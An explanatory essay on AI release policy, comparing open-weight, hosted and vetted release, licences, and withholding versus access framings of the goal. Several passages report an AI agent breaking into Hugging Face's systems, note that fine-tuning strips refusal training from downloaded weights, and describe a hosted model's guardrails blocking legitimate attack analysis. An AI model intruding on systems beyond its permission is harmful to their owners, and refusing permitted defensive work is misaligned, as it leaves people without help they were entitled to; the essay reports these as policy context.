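# Open access or restricted release: deciding who gets a powerful technology, and how the goal is framed

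## What is released, to whom, and what can be taken back

Release policy is the choice of who may use a powerful technology: everyone, only vetted users, or nobody until certain conditions are met. Governments have faced that choice over nuclear energy, encryption, research on dangerous viruses and satellite navigation. In artificial intelligence (AI), the companies that build the models have mostly made the choice, and the sharpest dispute is over models that anyone may download and keep. These made up more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) in 2025, according to *AI openness*, an OECD article. One side of the dispute would withhold a dangerous capability until somebody has shown it to be safe, while the other aims for wide access and wants a reason before anyone restricts it. Both positions rest on technical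 facts about what a model is and what happens once a copy leaves its developer.

### What the weights are

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and predicts the text that should follow. Engineers design the calculation's structure, called its architecture, but they do not choose the numbers the model multiplies by, called its weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights a little at a time, using an enormous body of text, until the predictions are good.

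Model weights cost far more to make than to copy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished product is a set of files. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), so it fits on one ordinary external hard drive.

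Anyone with a model's files and computers large enough to run them can use the model without contacting the developer. They can also train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning, to make it better at legal drafting, for example, or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The tendency to refuse is trained into the model's weights, and further training can remove it. Other protections are separate filters that check requests and answers on the developer's servers, and these do not come with the download. OpenAI warned that some users of its downloadable gpt-oss models would have to rebuild protections that its hosted products already had.

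A thief who copied a closed model's weights could do all of this too, and the developer would never have prepared that model for publication. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

### From internal use to open source

Openness comes in degrees. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels, from fully closed to fully open, on the basis of systems that appeared between 2018 and 2022. One of the six, staged release, is really a timetable for moving between the others. Solaiman also treats gating, where the developer picks its users, as a separate choice that can apply to a hosted model or to a download. With staging left out and vetted access in a row of its own, the range looks like this:

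| Level of access | What users can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, beyond looking at what the developer chooses to show | Everything, including keeping the model's existence secret |
| Vetted access | Approved users send requests to the model on its owner's servers | Choose the users, screen requests, watch use, close accounts, withdraw the model |
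| Hosted access through an app | Anyone types requests and reads answers | Screen requests, watch use, close accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Hosted access through a programming interface | Customers build the model into their own software and sometimes fine-tune it | The same, and cap how many requests each customer sends |
| Open weights | Anyone runs, studies, alters and passes on the model | Publish a newer version, or sue over a breach of the licence |
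| Open source | Anyone also examines how the developer trained the model, and can train a similar one | The same as with open weights |

Outsiders can't test a model while it stays inside the company. Solaiman notes that developers can publish flattering samples, such as images that show only animals or human silhouettes, which don't let anyone judge how a system depicts people.

Vetted access is limited to named organisations. The American company Anthropic chose it for its model Claude Mythos Preview after deciding against general release because of the model's capabilities. Under its *Project Glasswing*, launch partners such as Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, could use the model to find flaws in important software. As Solaiman points out, an approved user can still share a password or a screen, so vetting reduces the number of people with access but doesn't fix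 it exactly.

When the public can use a model but its owner hosts it, every request passes through the owner's machines. The owner can refuse the request, record it or close the account behind it. Attackers sometimes get past these controls using only well-chosen requests. The controls also stop people with good reasons for their requests. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* gives the example of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, after an agent running on OpenAI models broke into its systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a proprietary model, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. It then turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own infrastructure.

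Few people own hardware that could run the largest open-weight models, but they can use these models through hosting providers. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Most charged the same price as Moonshot. For customers of the other providers, this works much like ordinary hosted access, but Moonshot cannot see their requests or close their accounts, so any screening is left to the provider.

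The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, sets a stricter test and expects the data itself. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, meets this test, but most of the famous downloadable models do not. DeepSeek (2025) announced its R1 model as "fully open-source", for example, while Bengio and colleagues class it as open-weight. The distinction matters less to anyone worried about control, because weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. Data and code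 help people to understand it and to train others like it.

### Why publication is final

A developer that publishes weights cannot recall them. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but anyone who has saved or re-uploaded a copy still has it. Copies multiply quickly. The Hugging Face page for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has recorded 410,074 downloads in a single month and lists 37 quantized versions, in which the model's numbers are rounded so that it takes up less memory. One user may download the same files many times, but even a small fraction of that many copies would make a recall impossible.

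Flaws are also harder to fix after the weights are released. A company that hosts a model can correct it on its own servers, and every user gets the new version at once. A developer of open weights can publish a corrected file but cannot make anyone switch to it. OpenAI wrote of gpt-oss that after release it could not add mitigations or revoke access, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

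A developer can restrict or widen access to a model it hosts. In June 2026 a US government directive made Anthropic switch off two hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer in a single evening, as Nolan reported in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*. Widening access is no harder. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only on its own platform from 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Meta launched Muse Spark without open weights in April 2026, and an open version was out by October. But when Meta turned to closed release in spring 2026, it could not withdraw its earlier Llama models, because other people had copies on their own computers.

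Much of the case for waiting is that a developer that hosts a model today can still publish it next month, with more evidence, but cannot take back a published model, even if someone later discovers a new danger. So if wrongly waiting and wrongly publishing are about equally likely and equally bad, it is better to host first.

The argument is sound, but it treats only one kind of loss as permanent. People who go without a useful model for a year do not get that year back, and the concentration of power in a few rich companies, Solaiman's main worry about closed release, may also be hard to reverse. Permanence can also be a benefit. A hospital or a small country that builds on downloaded weights knows that no company or foreign government can switch them off, which has been more than a theoretical concern since June 2026. Whether a release can be reversed also matters less when a comparable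 model is already public, which tends to happen fairly soon if, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

Hosted release cannot be fully reversed either. A developer that closes its server cannot retrieve the answers users have saved, and other developers can train their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation. Weights can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked after twelve days.

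### What a licence can hold back

Developers who publish weights often try to keep some control by contract. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek's models, gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 have permissive licences. Other developers write their own licences, whose conditions Lambert sorts into revenue thresholds, branding rules and restrictions on use.

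A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3 commercially if its group took in more than $20 million over any twelve months. The licence of the previous version, K2, only required very large products to display the model's name. The technology blog Interconnected called the new figure "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. A manufacturer that runs K3 for its own staff does not need the agreement. GLM-5.3 has a clause for the same kind of business, but it starts at $10 billion and requires the company to pass a security review whose scope Z.ai determines. Brand and Lambert noted in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (2026) that the licence never defines the "affiliates" whose revenue counts towards the limit. Meta's Llama licences and the terms of Google's older Gemma models list forbidden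 uses.

Conditions like these disqualify a licence as open source. A model can also have a true open-source licence without being open source itself. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 but released only the weights, as Saini pointed out in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026).

Brand and Lambert saw a national pattern in September 2026, with Google and Meta moving to permissive terms while the leading Chinese developers became more restrictive. The models' capability may explain this better than the developers' nationality. Muse Glimmer is a family of small models meant for laptops, while the stronger Muse Spark has a $20 million threshold like Moonshot's, according to Lambert's October lecture. Neither explanation fits DeepSeek, which still uses the MIT licence.

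Licence terms restrain users who have something to lose, such as a cloud company with assets and a reputation. A criminal group running the model on rented machines will ignore them, and the developer may never learn that the group exists. Courts have tested few of these terms, so it is uncertain how well they would hold up even against law-abiding users. Licences probably do more to determine who earns money from a model than to prevent its misuse.

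### Who decides

Seven releases mark the main turns since 2019:

| Date | Model and developer | Form of release |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI | Open weights, in four sizes over nine months |
| February 2023 | LLaMA, Meta | Downloadable weights, at first for researchers who applied |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek | Open weights, MIT licence |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss, OpenAI | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
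| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Vetted access only |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | Open weights, custom licence |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | Open weights, custom licence, after a two-week delay |

In each case the developer decided how to release the technology. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that the organisations building these systems largely determined how they were released, and that no standards body existed to define a responsible release. Developers still mostly make that decision, so much depends on company strategy. OpenAI published no open-weight language model between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, a gap of about six years. It returned to stop being on the "wrong side of history", according to the headline of Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025). Meta changed course twice within months. Muse Spark was its first model without open weights,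 according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta returned to open release in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer and an essay in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

Governments are taking a growing share of the decision. The directive of June 2026 overrode Anthropic's choice about models it was already selling. For open weights, the American Action Forum lists measures that the Trump administration has been considering. It could issue official warnings about Chinese developers, put public pressure on American companies that use their models, or add the developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would bar Americans from accessing their technology without a licence. These measures would work through the companies that adopt the models, since nobody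 can withdraw files that have already been downloaded.

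## Stating the goal: withhold until safe, or extend access

Two people can agree about what a model can do, and that nobody can recall its weights once they are released, but still disagree about whether to publish it. One may state the goal as keeping a dangerous capability back until its developer has met set conditions (the withholding framing), and the other as extending a useful capability to people, with restrictions as exceptions that need a reason (the access framing). Each framing includes a burden of proof, a rule about which side must make its case and what happens if it can't. This rule often decides the outcome because evidence about a new capability is usually thin.

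### The case for withholding

The argument runs as follows:

1. Some uses of a powerful technology would do harm that nobody could undo or compensate.
2. Neither developers nor regulators can foresee all of those uses.
3. A developer can release later what it holds back today, but cannot take back what it has published.
4. So whoever wants to release the technology must first show that it is safe enough.

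In environmental law this kind of reasoning is called the precautionary principle, and it has a weak and a strong wording. The weak wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A government that accepts this may require safety tests before experts agree that a model is dangerous, but it still has to consider the cost, and nobody has to prove the model safe. The strong wording is in the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners issued in 1998. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and only this wording supports the conclusion that a developer must wait.

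The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong wording forbids every option, because holding back carries risks too. If a model could find the flaws in a hospital's software, keeping it from the hospital leaves those flaws in place, and nobody can prove that this is safe either. To answer him, defenders have to limit the principle to cases where only one choice could end in catastrophe. They also have to define "proof of safety" as passing specified tests, because no test can rule out a use that nobody has thought of, and a literal demand for proof would never end.

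In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons are grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where a battery, a piece of metal and some glass are enough to build one. Other scientists would rediscover the method even if it were kept secret, and the materials would be too common to confiscate.

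Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

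The range of users' motives matters most for release policy, because one person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million and a developer's users are a random sample of the population. The chance that at least one user is such a person is then about 1% with ten thousand users, 63% with a million and over 99.99% with ten million.

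Modest restrictions reduce risk less than one would expect from these numbers. Nobody knows how many ill-disposed people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new technology; it might be one or many thousands. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely and estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. By the same reasoning, a hundredfold cut would reduce it by between a third and two-thirds. So limiting access to a small vetted group instead of releasing a technology publicly could reduce the risk a great deal, but turning away a few suspicious customers would not.

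Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody had produced a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worried that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy. A flat trend would not refute the hypothesis, since a black ball would be a break with the past. But without any trend, there is little basis for estimating how likely a black ball is, and justifying a burdensome policy requires some estimate.

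The hypothesis also gives only limited support to withholding. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best and thinks that restricting materials works only against some threats. General protection would require effective global governance and policing that could stop almost any individual before they act, which means constant surveillance. Supporters of access see that remedy as a danger in itself. Withholding suits a narrower problem, where a technology is at first hard to use and needs special equipment, so that a few years of screening give protective technologies time to be developed. Bostrom suggests, for example, an arrangement similar to hosted access, in which a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own synthesis machines.

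### The case for access

The opposing argument has a similar shape:

1. People want different things, and each person usually judges their own ends better than a company or an official can.
2. A capability that only a few people hold gives them power over everyone else, and others can check that power if they hold the capability too.
3. Those who impose a restriction seldom bear its cost, and those who do bear it often never learn what they missed.
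4. So whoever wants to restrict the technology must first show that the restriction is necessary.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer calls the resulting rule permissionless innovation. People may try new things by default, and anyone who favours precaution has to explain why regulators should stop them in advance. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, applied much the same rule to powerful open models. Governments would permit these models unless they posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. An estimate of large and probable harm would not justify restricting them if the estimate was unreliable. The commentary also listed other ways to stop harm, such as having banks block transactions and suppliers control the ingredients of weapons.

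The paper claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is now out of date, because seven months later Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public over what it could do to widely used software. The paper's rule still works, because it lets regulators act once they have good evidence of danger.

The capability approach of Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, offers a reason to care about access that has little to do with markets. Sen argued that a society should judge how well people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be, rather than by their income or possessions. ("Capability" here means a person's freedom, not a model's skill.) In Sen's example, a bicycle doesn't give mobility to someone whose disability prevents them from riding it. By this standard, AI matters when it lets a person do something they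 couldn't do before, such as get medical advice in a village without a doctor.

The approach sets a demanding standard for supporters of open weights. Free weights add nothing to the capabilities of someone with no machine to run them, while a free hosted app in that person's language might add a lot. Being able to stay alive and healthy is also a capability, so a release that exposes people to attack can reduce their capabilities overall.

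Human rights law supports access with similar limits. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and a 1966 covenant made a version of this right binding on the states that ratify it. A state may limit the right only by law and only to promote the general welfare, so a state that restricts access must justify doing so. But the right to benefit from science doesn't include access to every tool, since a patient can benefit from a new drug without using the model that designed it. The United Nations committee that interprets the covenant also endorsed the precautionary principle in its 2020 comment on science.

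Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known recent case for access in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026. He argues that no single superintelligence (an AI beyond human capacity) could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict. In his view, safety has to come from a balance of power among many people, each with an AI agent that pursues that person's goals, and individuals should face restrictions only "when truly required". He worries more about centralisation than about any specific risk others raise, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about that ranking. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic more than a monopoly can accept most of the essay's premises and still want to delay release.

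Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, collected replies from critics. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who wants governments to pause advanced AI, said that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far smarter. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open source but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. Lane's point is a problem for an argument about balance of power, because a billion agents from one company may share the same flaws and would do little to check that company.

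### If everyone had the same lawyer

Zuckerberg's main thought experiment is about a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had it, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had it, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more money and skill. The essay then applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business.

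Research on human lawyers supports part of this. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire workers, in which an arbitrator had to choose one side's final offer. In their model, a lawyer shifts the expected award by an amount *a* towards the side that hires one, and charges a fee *x*. Compared with a dispute in which neither side has a lawyer, the two sides gain or lose as follows:

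| | Union has no lawyer | Union has a lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer has no lawyer | Both: 0 | Employer: −*a*; union: *a* − *x* |
| Employer has a lawyer | Employer: *a* − *x*; union: −*a* | Both: −*x* |

If *a* is larger than *x*, each side does better with a lawyer whatever the other side does. Both therefore hire one, their effects on the award cancel, and each side pays *x* for the award it could have expected anyway. In New Jersey, *a* was about equal for the two sides. Lawyers became nearly universal there, although having them on both sides did not appear to change the results and agreeing to do without them would have been cheaper.

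Equal lawyers therefore cancel each other out, and a person who faces a lawyer alone gains a lot from getting one. If AI brings *x* close to zero, most of the waste disappears too. Zuckerberg is right about this case, provided the lawyers really are equal. But Meta plans to offer free versions and to auction extra computing power to people who want more. In another version of Ashenfelter and colleagues' model, where *a* grows with spending, a landlord who buys a thousand hours of machine reasoning still outmatches a tenant on the free plan.

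Whether equal tools cancel out also depends on the setting. In a pay dispute, two known opponents contest one sum, a neutral person decides, and the other side's offer limits how badly either can lose. Business supports Zuckerberg's argument, because when all competitors get better tools, their customers get better and cheaper products. In computer security, equal tools can leave the attacker ahead, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.

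Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equally good tools. The defender goes first and repairs everything it finds. If each tool finds 90% of the flaws, the attacker is almost certain to find one that the defender missed. At 99% the attacker's chance is still 63%, and at 99.9% it drops to about 10%. The advantage therefore stays with the attacker until the tools are nearly perfect, then shifts to the defender. Zuckerberg's long-run claim that superintelligence will make most of the world's code verifiably secure may well be true of nearly perfect tools, but a developer deciding on a release has to judge the model it has now.

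If attackers and defenders use the same model and it always finds the same flaws, defenders who get access first can fix every flaw the attackers would find. A head start for defenders is then worth more than equal access.

The argument is even harder to make for biology, because being able to make a dangerous virus doesn't protect anyone from somebody else's. Protection takes vaccines, factories and clinical trials, which are all slower and more expensive than an attack might be. Zuckerberg notes that harmful synthesis has been possible for decades and has rarely been a significant problem, perhaps because it offers criminals little money. The essay proposes tighter control of physical materials, faster approval of treatments, and a change of strategy if harmful examples emerge, though only a company that still hosts its model could make that change.

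The essay's approach to security may be sensible, but it relies on giving defenders more than everyone else has, rather than on equality. The essay predicts that defenders will have more computing power than attackers and sometimes more advanced models, and it proposes giving the government early versions of models still in training.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Supporters of access often call their goal the democratisation of AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people use the phrase for four different aims.

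Democratising use means more people can use AI, as when Microsoft promised to take it out of the "ivory towers". Democratising development means more people can help build and adapt it. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers helped develop BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Democratising profits means sharing the money, for example through a "windfall clause", under which a company commits to donate part of its profits if they exceed, say, 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means giving the people AI affects a say in decisions about it, for instance through legislation or an assembly whose members are chosen by lot.

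Publishing a model's weights mainly helps people develop and use AI, and gives the public no say in whether to release the model. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended publishing Stable Diffusion by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the most powerful technology, though his own company was also unelected. Seger and colleagues remarked that he was arguing for spreading control over AI and did not address who should make the high-stakes decision to release a model.

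The aims can conflict. If the public wants a capability restricted, democratic governance means less use. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would benefit much from using it, and a malicious user could use it to find new toxins. A small group could operate the tool while everyone who needs the medicines gets them. They conclude that governance comes before the other three aims, because wider use, development and profit-sharing are good only if they match the interests and values of the people affected. They suggest that anyone who just means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

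Supporters of access can reply with the liberal idea, which Zuckerberg appeals to, that people naturally hold all rights and give some up only to protect the common good. On that view, a majority can't withhold a tool just because it would rather others didn't have it. It is also unclear whose majority should count, since a vote in one country could decide what people in every other country may use.

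*Democratization* is a common term in research on machine learning and language processing, but 75% of the papers examined in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) never state its goal. Those that do mostly mean access and use. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) tried to make the governance meaning more concrete with a scale of increasingly democratic decision-making. They counted Meta's Community Forums, which consult members of the public, as an early step. Zuckerberg's essay doesn't go that far on release decisions. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, so the decision no longer rests with one person, but the public still has no part in it.

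### One capability under two rules

The framings are easiest to compare as rules for the same case. Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. The capability is dual-use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends: a hospital could use it to repair its systems and a criminal could use it to break in. A legislator who favours withholding might write:

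*A developer may not offer this capability outside the company until an independent evaluator has found that its safeguards reliably prevent serious misuse. The restriction lasts until the evaluator makes that finding.*

A legislator who favours access might write:

*A developer may offer this capability to anyone. A regulator may restrict it for six months by showing, on published evidence, that release would add a serious risk that no milder measure would prevent. The restriction then lapses unless the regulator proves its case again.*

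| | Withholding rule | Access rule |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The capability stays inside the company | The developer may release it |
| Burden of proof | On the developer | On the regulator |
| What the evaluator or regulator measures | The worst that users could do with the model, and how often its safeguards fail | The harm that release would add, and whether a milder measure would prevent it |
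| Result if the evidence is unclear | No release | Release |
| End of the restriction | When the developer passes, which may be never | After six months, unless the regulator renews it |

Whether a model is released can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose, for illustration, that experts put the chance of the release leading to a major attack at between 0.1% and 5%. The attack would cost $100 billion, and the release would bring benefits worth $1 billion. The expected harm is then between $100 million and $5 billion. Under the withholding rule, the developer has to show that even the highest estimate of harm is smaller than the benefit. Under the access rule, the regulator has to show that even the lowest estimate is larger than the benefit. Neither can do so, so the same evidence blocks the release under the withholding rule and allows it under the access rule. Better evidence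 would make the choice of rule matter less. If further research narrowed the chance to between 2% and 5%, both rules would block the release, and if it narrowed the chance to between 0.1% and 0.5%, both would allow it.

The two rules also require different evidence. Applying the access rule requires estimating marginal risk, the harm expected with the release minus the harm expected without it. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that this is the right measure for open models. A supporter of withholding could accept the measure and still object that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

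Neither rule works as written. The withholding rule needs a deadline, because it becomes a permanent ban if the evaluator never reaches a decision. The access rule lets a developer publish weights before the regulator has looked at them, and restricting them after publication is useless, so the rule needs advance notice and some testing before release. The AI Frontiers commentary concedes this and would, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release, have developers share the findings with government institutes, and make them document their decision.

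OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) also mixes the two goals. It rejects both unrestricted release and confining advanced cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations. Its stated goal is to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. These defenders include small hospitals, school districts and water utilities. Many of them could not operate the models themselves, so OpenAI intends to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries.

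The means are closer to withholding. Ordinary users get a model with default safeguards. Anyone who wants a more capable or permissive one has to verify their identity, state their purpose and accept monitoring, and the requirements grow with the capability. The burden of proof therefore falls on the user, and OpenAI can later reduce or remove the access. The plan's subtitle refers to "democratizing" cyber defence, but in Seger and colleagues' terms the plan democratises only use, and OpenAI decides who counts as trusted. The plan also depends on hosting.

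### Whether the wording changes opinions

Companies and politicians presumably choose a framing partly because they expect it to win support. No published experiment appears to have tested whether framing affects support for release policy by randomly showing people either a withholding or an access version of the same rule. The closest experiments vary the purpose of a regulation, or what people read before giving an opinion.

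*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between pairs of invented policies whose features varied. Each policy was meant to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI. The policies also differed in who would write the rules and whether they would be national or international. People generally put safety first, especially those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them. The experiment comes close to testing the goal itself, but innovation isn't the same as access, which can be promised for the sake of safety, as it is in OpenAI's plan.

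Experiments with news articles give a better idea of how much framing can change people's opinions. In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 American adults a short definition of AI and randomly chose some of them to read an article of about 400 words on its benefits or its risks. The article on risks raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. It also raised agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI applications, a statement close to the strong precautionary principle. The article on benefits had no clear effect on either answer.

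*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,142 people in the United States saw messages about AI's effect on the environment. Hopeful messages lowered support for regulation, while negative ones raised it.

Shorter messages seem to have less effect. In an earlier American experiment, 58% of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read one hopeful sentence and 55% of those who read one frightening sentence. A bill's opening clause is closer in length to those sentences than to an article, so choosing "withhold" or "extend" there probably has little effect on the public.

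Some critics fear that talk of catastrophe, common in the withholding framing, distracts people from the harm AI already does. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants saw headlines about catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms or benefits. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. The experiments tested individuals, and attention may shift differently in parliaments and funding bodies.

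Opinion polls suggest that support for withholding depends far more on the alternative than on tone. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll in which 1,007 likely American voters chose between pairs of policies. Given a choice between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, 63% chose the ban. Only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. This 42-point gap is a reason to distrust any single figure for public support for withholding, though it is not a framing effect, because voters were choosing between different policies.

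Large majorities also accept opposite burdens of proof when pollsters ask about them separately. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the same month, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reported that 80% of 1,690 American adults would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". That question covers only systems already shown to be dangerous, so the result doesn't measure what people would want while the evidence was still unclear.

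## Setting the conditions under which a technology is held back

Under one of the two rules drafted for the flaw-finding model, an evaluator must find that safeguards "reliably" prevent misuse. Under the other, a regulator must find a "serious" risk. Neither rule defines its key word. A promise to hold a model back until it is safe also leaves "safe" undefined, so people who agree to it may discover later that they had different tests in mind, or no test at all.

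### The five parts of a condition

A usable condition has five parts: a capability that triggers the restriction, a test for that capability, someone to certify the result, a consequence, and an end date or review. AI companies often call such a rule an if-then commitment. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk by the policy lead of a nonprofit that designs capability tests, covers a common version in which a test result triggers stricter protection of the model's weights.

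The trigger for holding back a model should describe what the model can do in the world. OpenAI sets its triggers in the Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023 that ties precautions to a model's abilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

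No company can test a model by letting it attack real power stations, so the tests cover less than the condition for holding the model back. One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, consists of 20 serious software flaws (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). A model might exploit all 20 and still fail against a network whose staff notice the attack. A capable model might also fail the test only because the testers prompted it badly. The condition therefore has to include a rule for unclear results, and that rule determines who bears the burden of proof.

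Someone then has to certify that the result meets the trigger. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework from June 2026, would have each leading developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. That is better than self-assessment, but a developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. A government agency would avoid that problem, though it may lack the staff or access to judge well.

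Restrictions can apply to training, to use inside the company, or to release. A rule that covers only release doesn't address theft of the weights, or harm a model causes while its developer is still testing it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, calls limits on development itself "capability restraint". Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists it as one of three things that safe development depends on, along with progress on safety and the ability to evaluate risk. The available restrictions also depend on how a model is released. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A government can reverse the release of a hosted model,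 but not of published weights.

An end date for the restriction matters because the officials who certify models have a reason to keep waiting. They will be blamed if they clear a dangerous model, but few people will notice if a useful one never comes out. A fixed end date forces them to justify the restriction again, and a scheduled review at least forces a decision.

### Four texts compared

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

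"Pacing the Frontier" is a short open letter of 28 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatories from leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the idea and said that AI progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it, but did not specify how fast that was.

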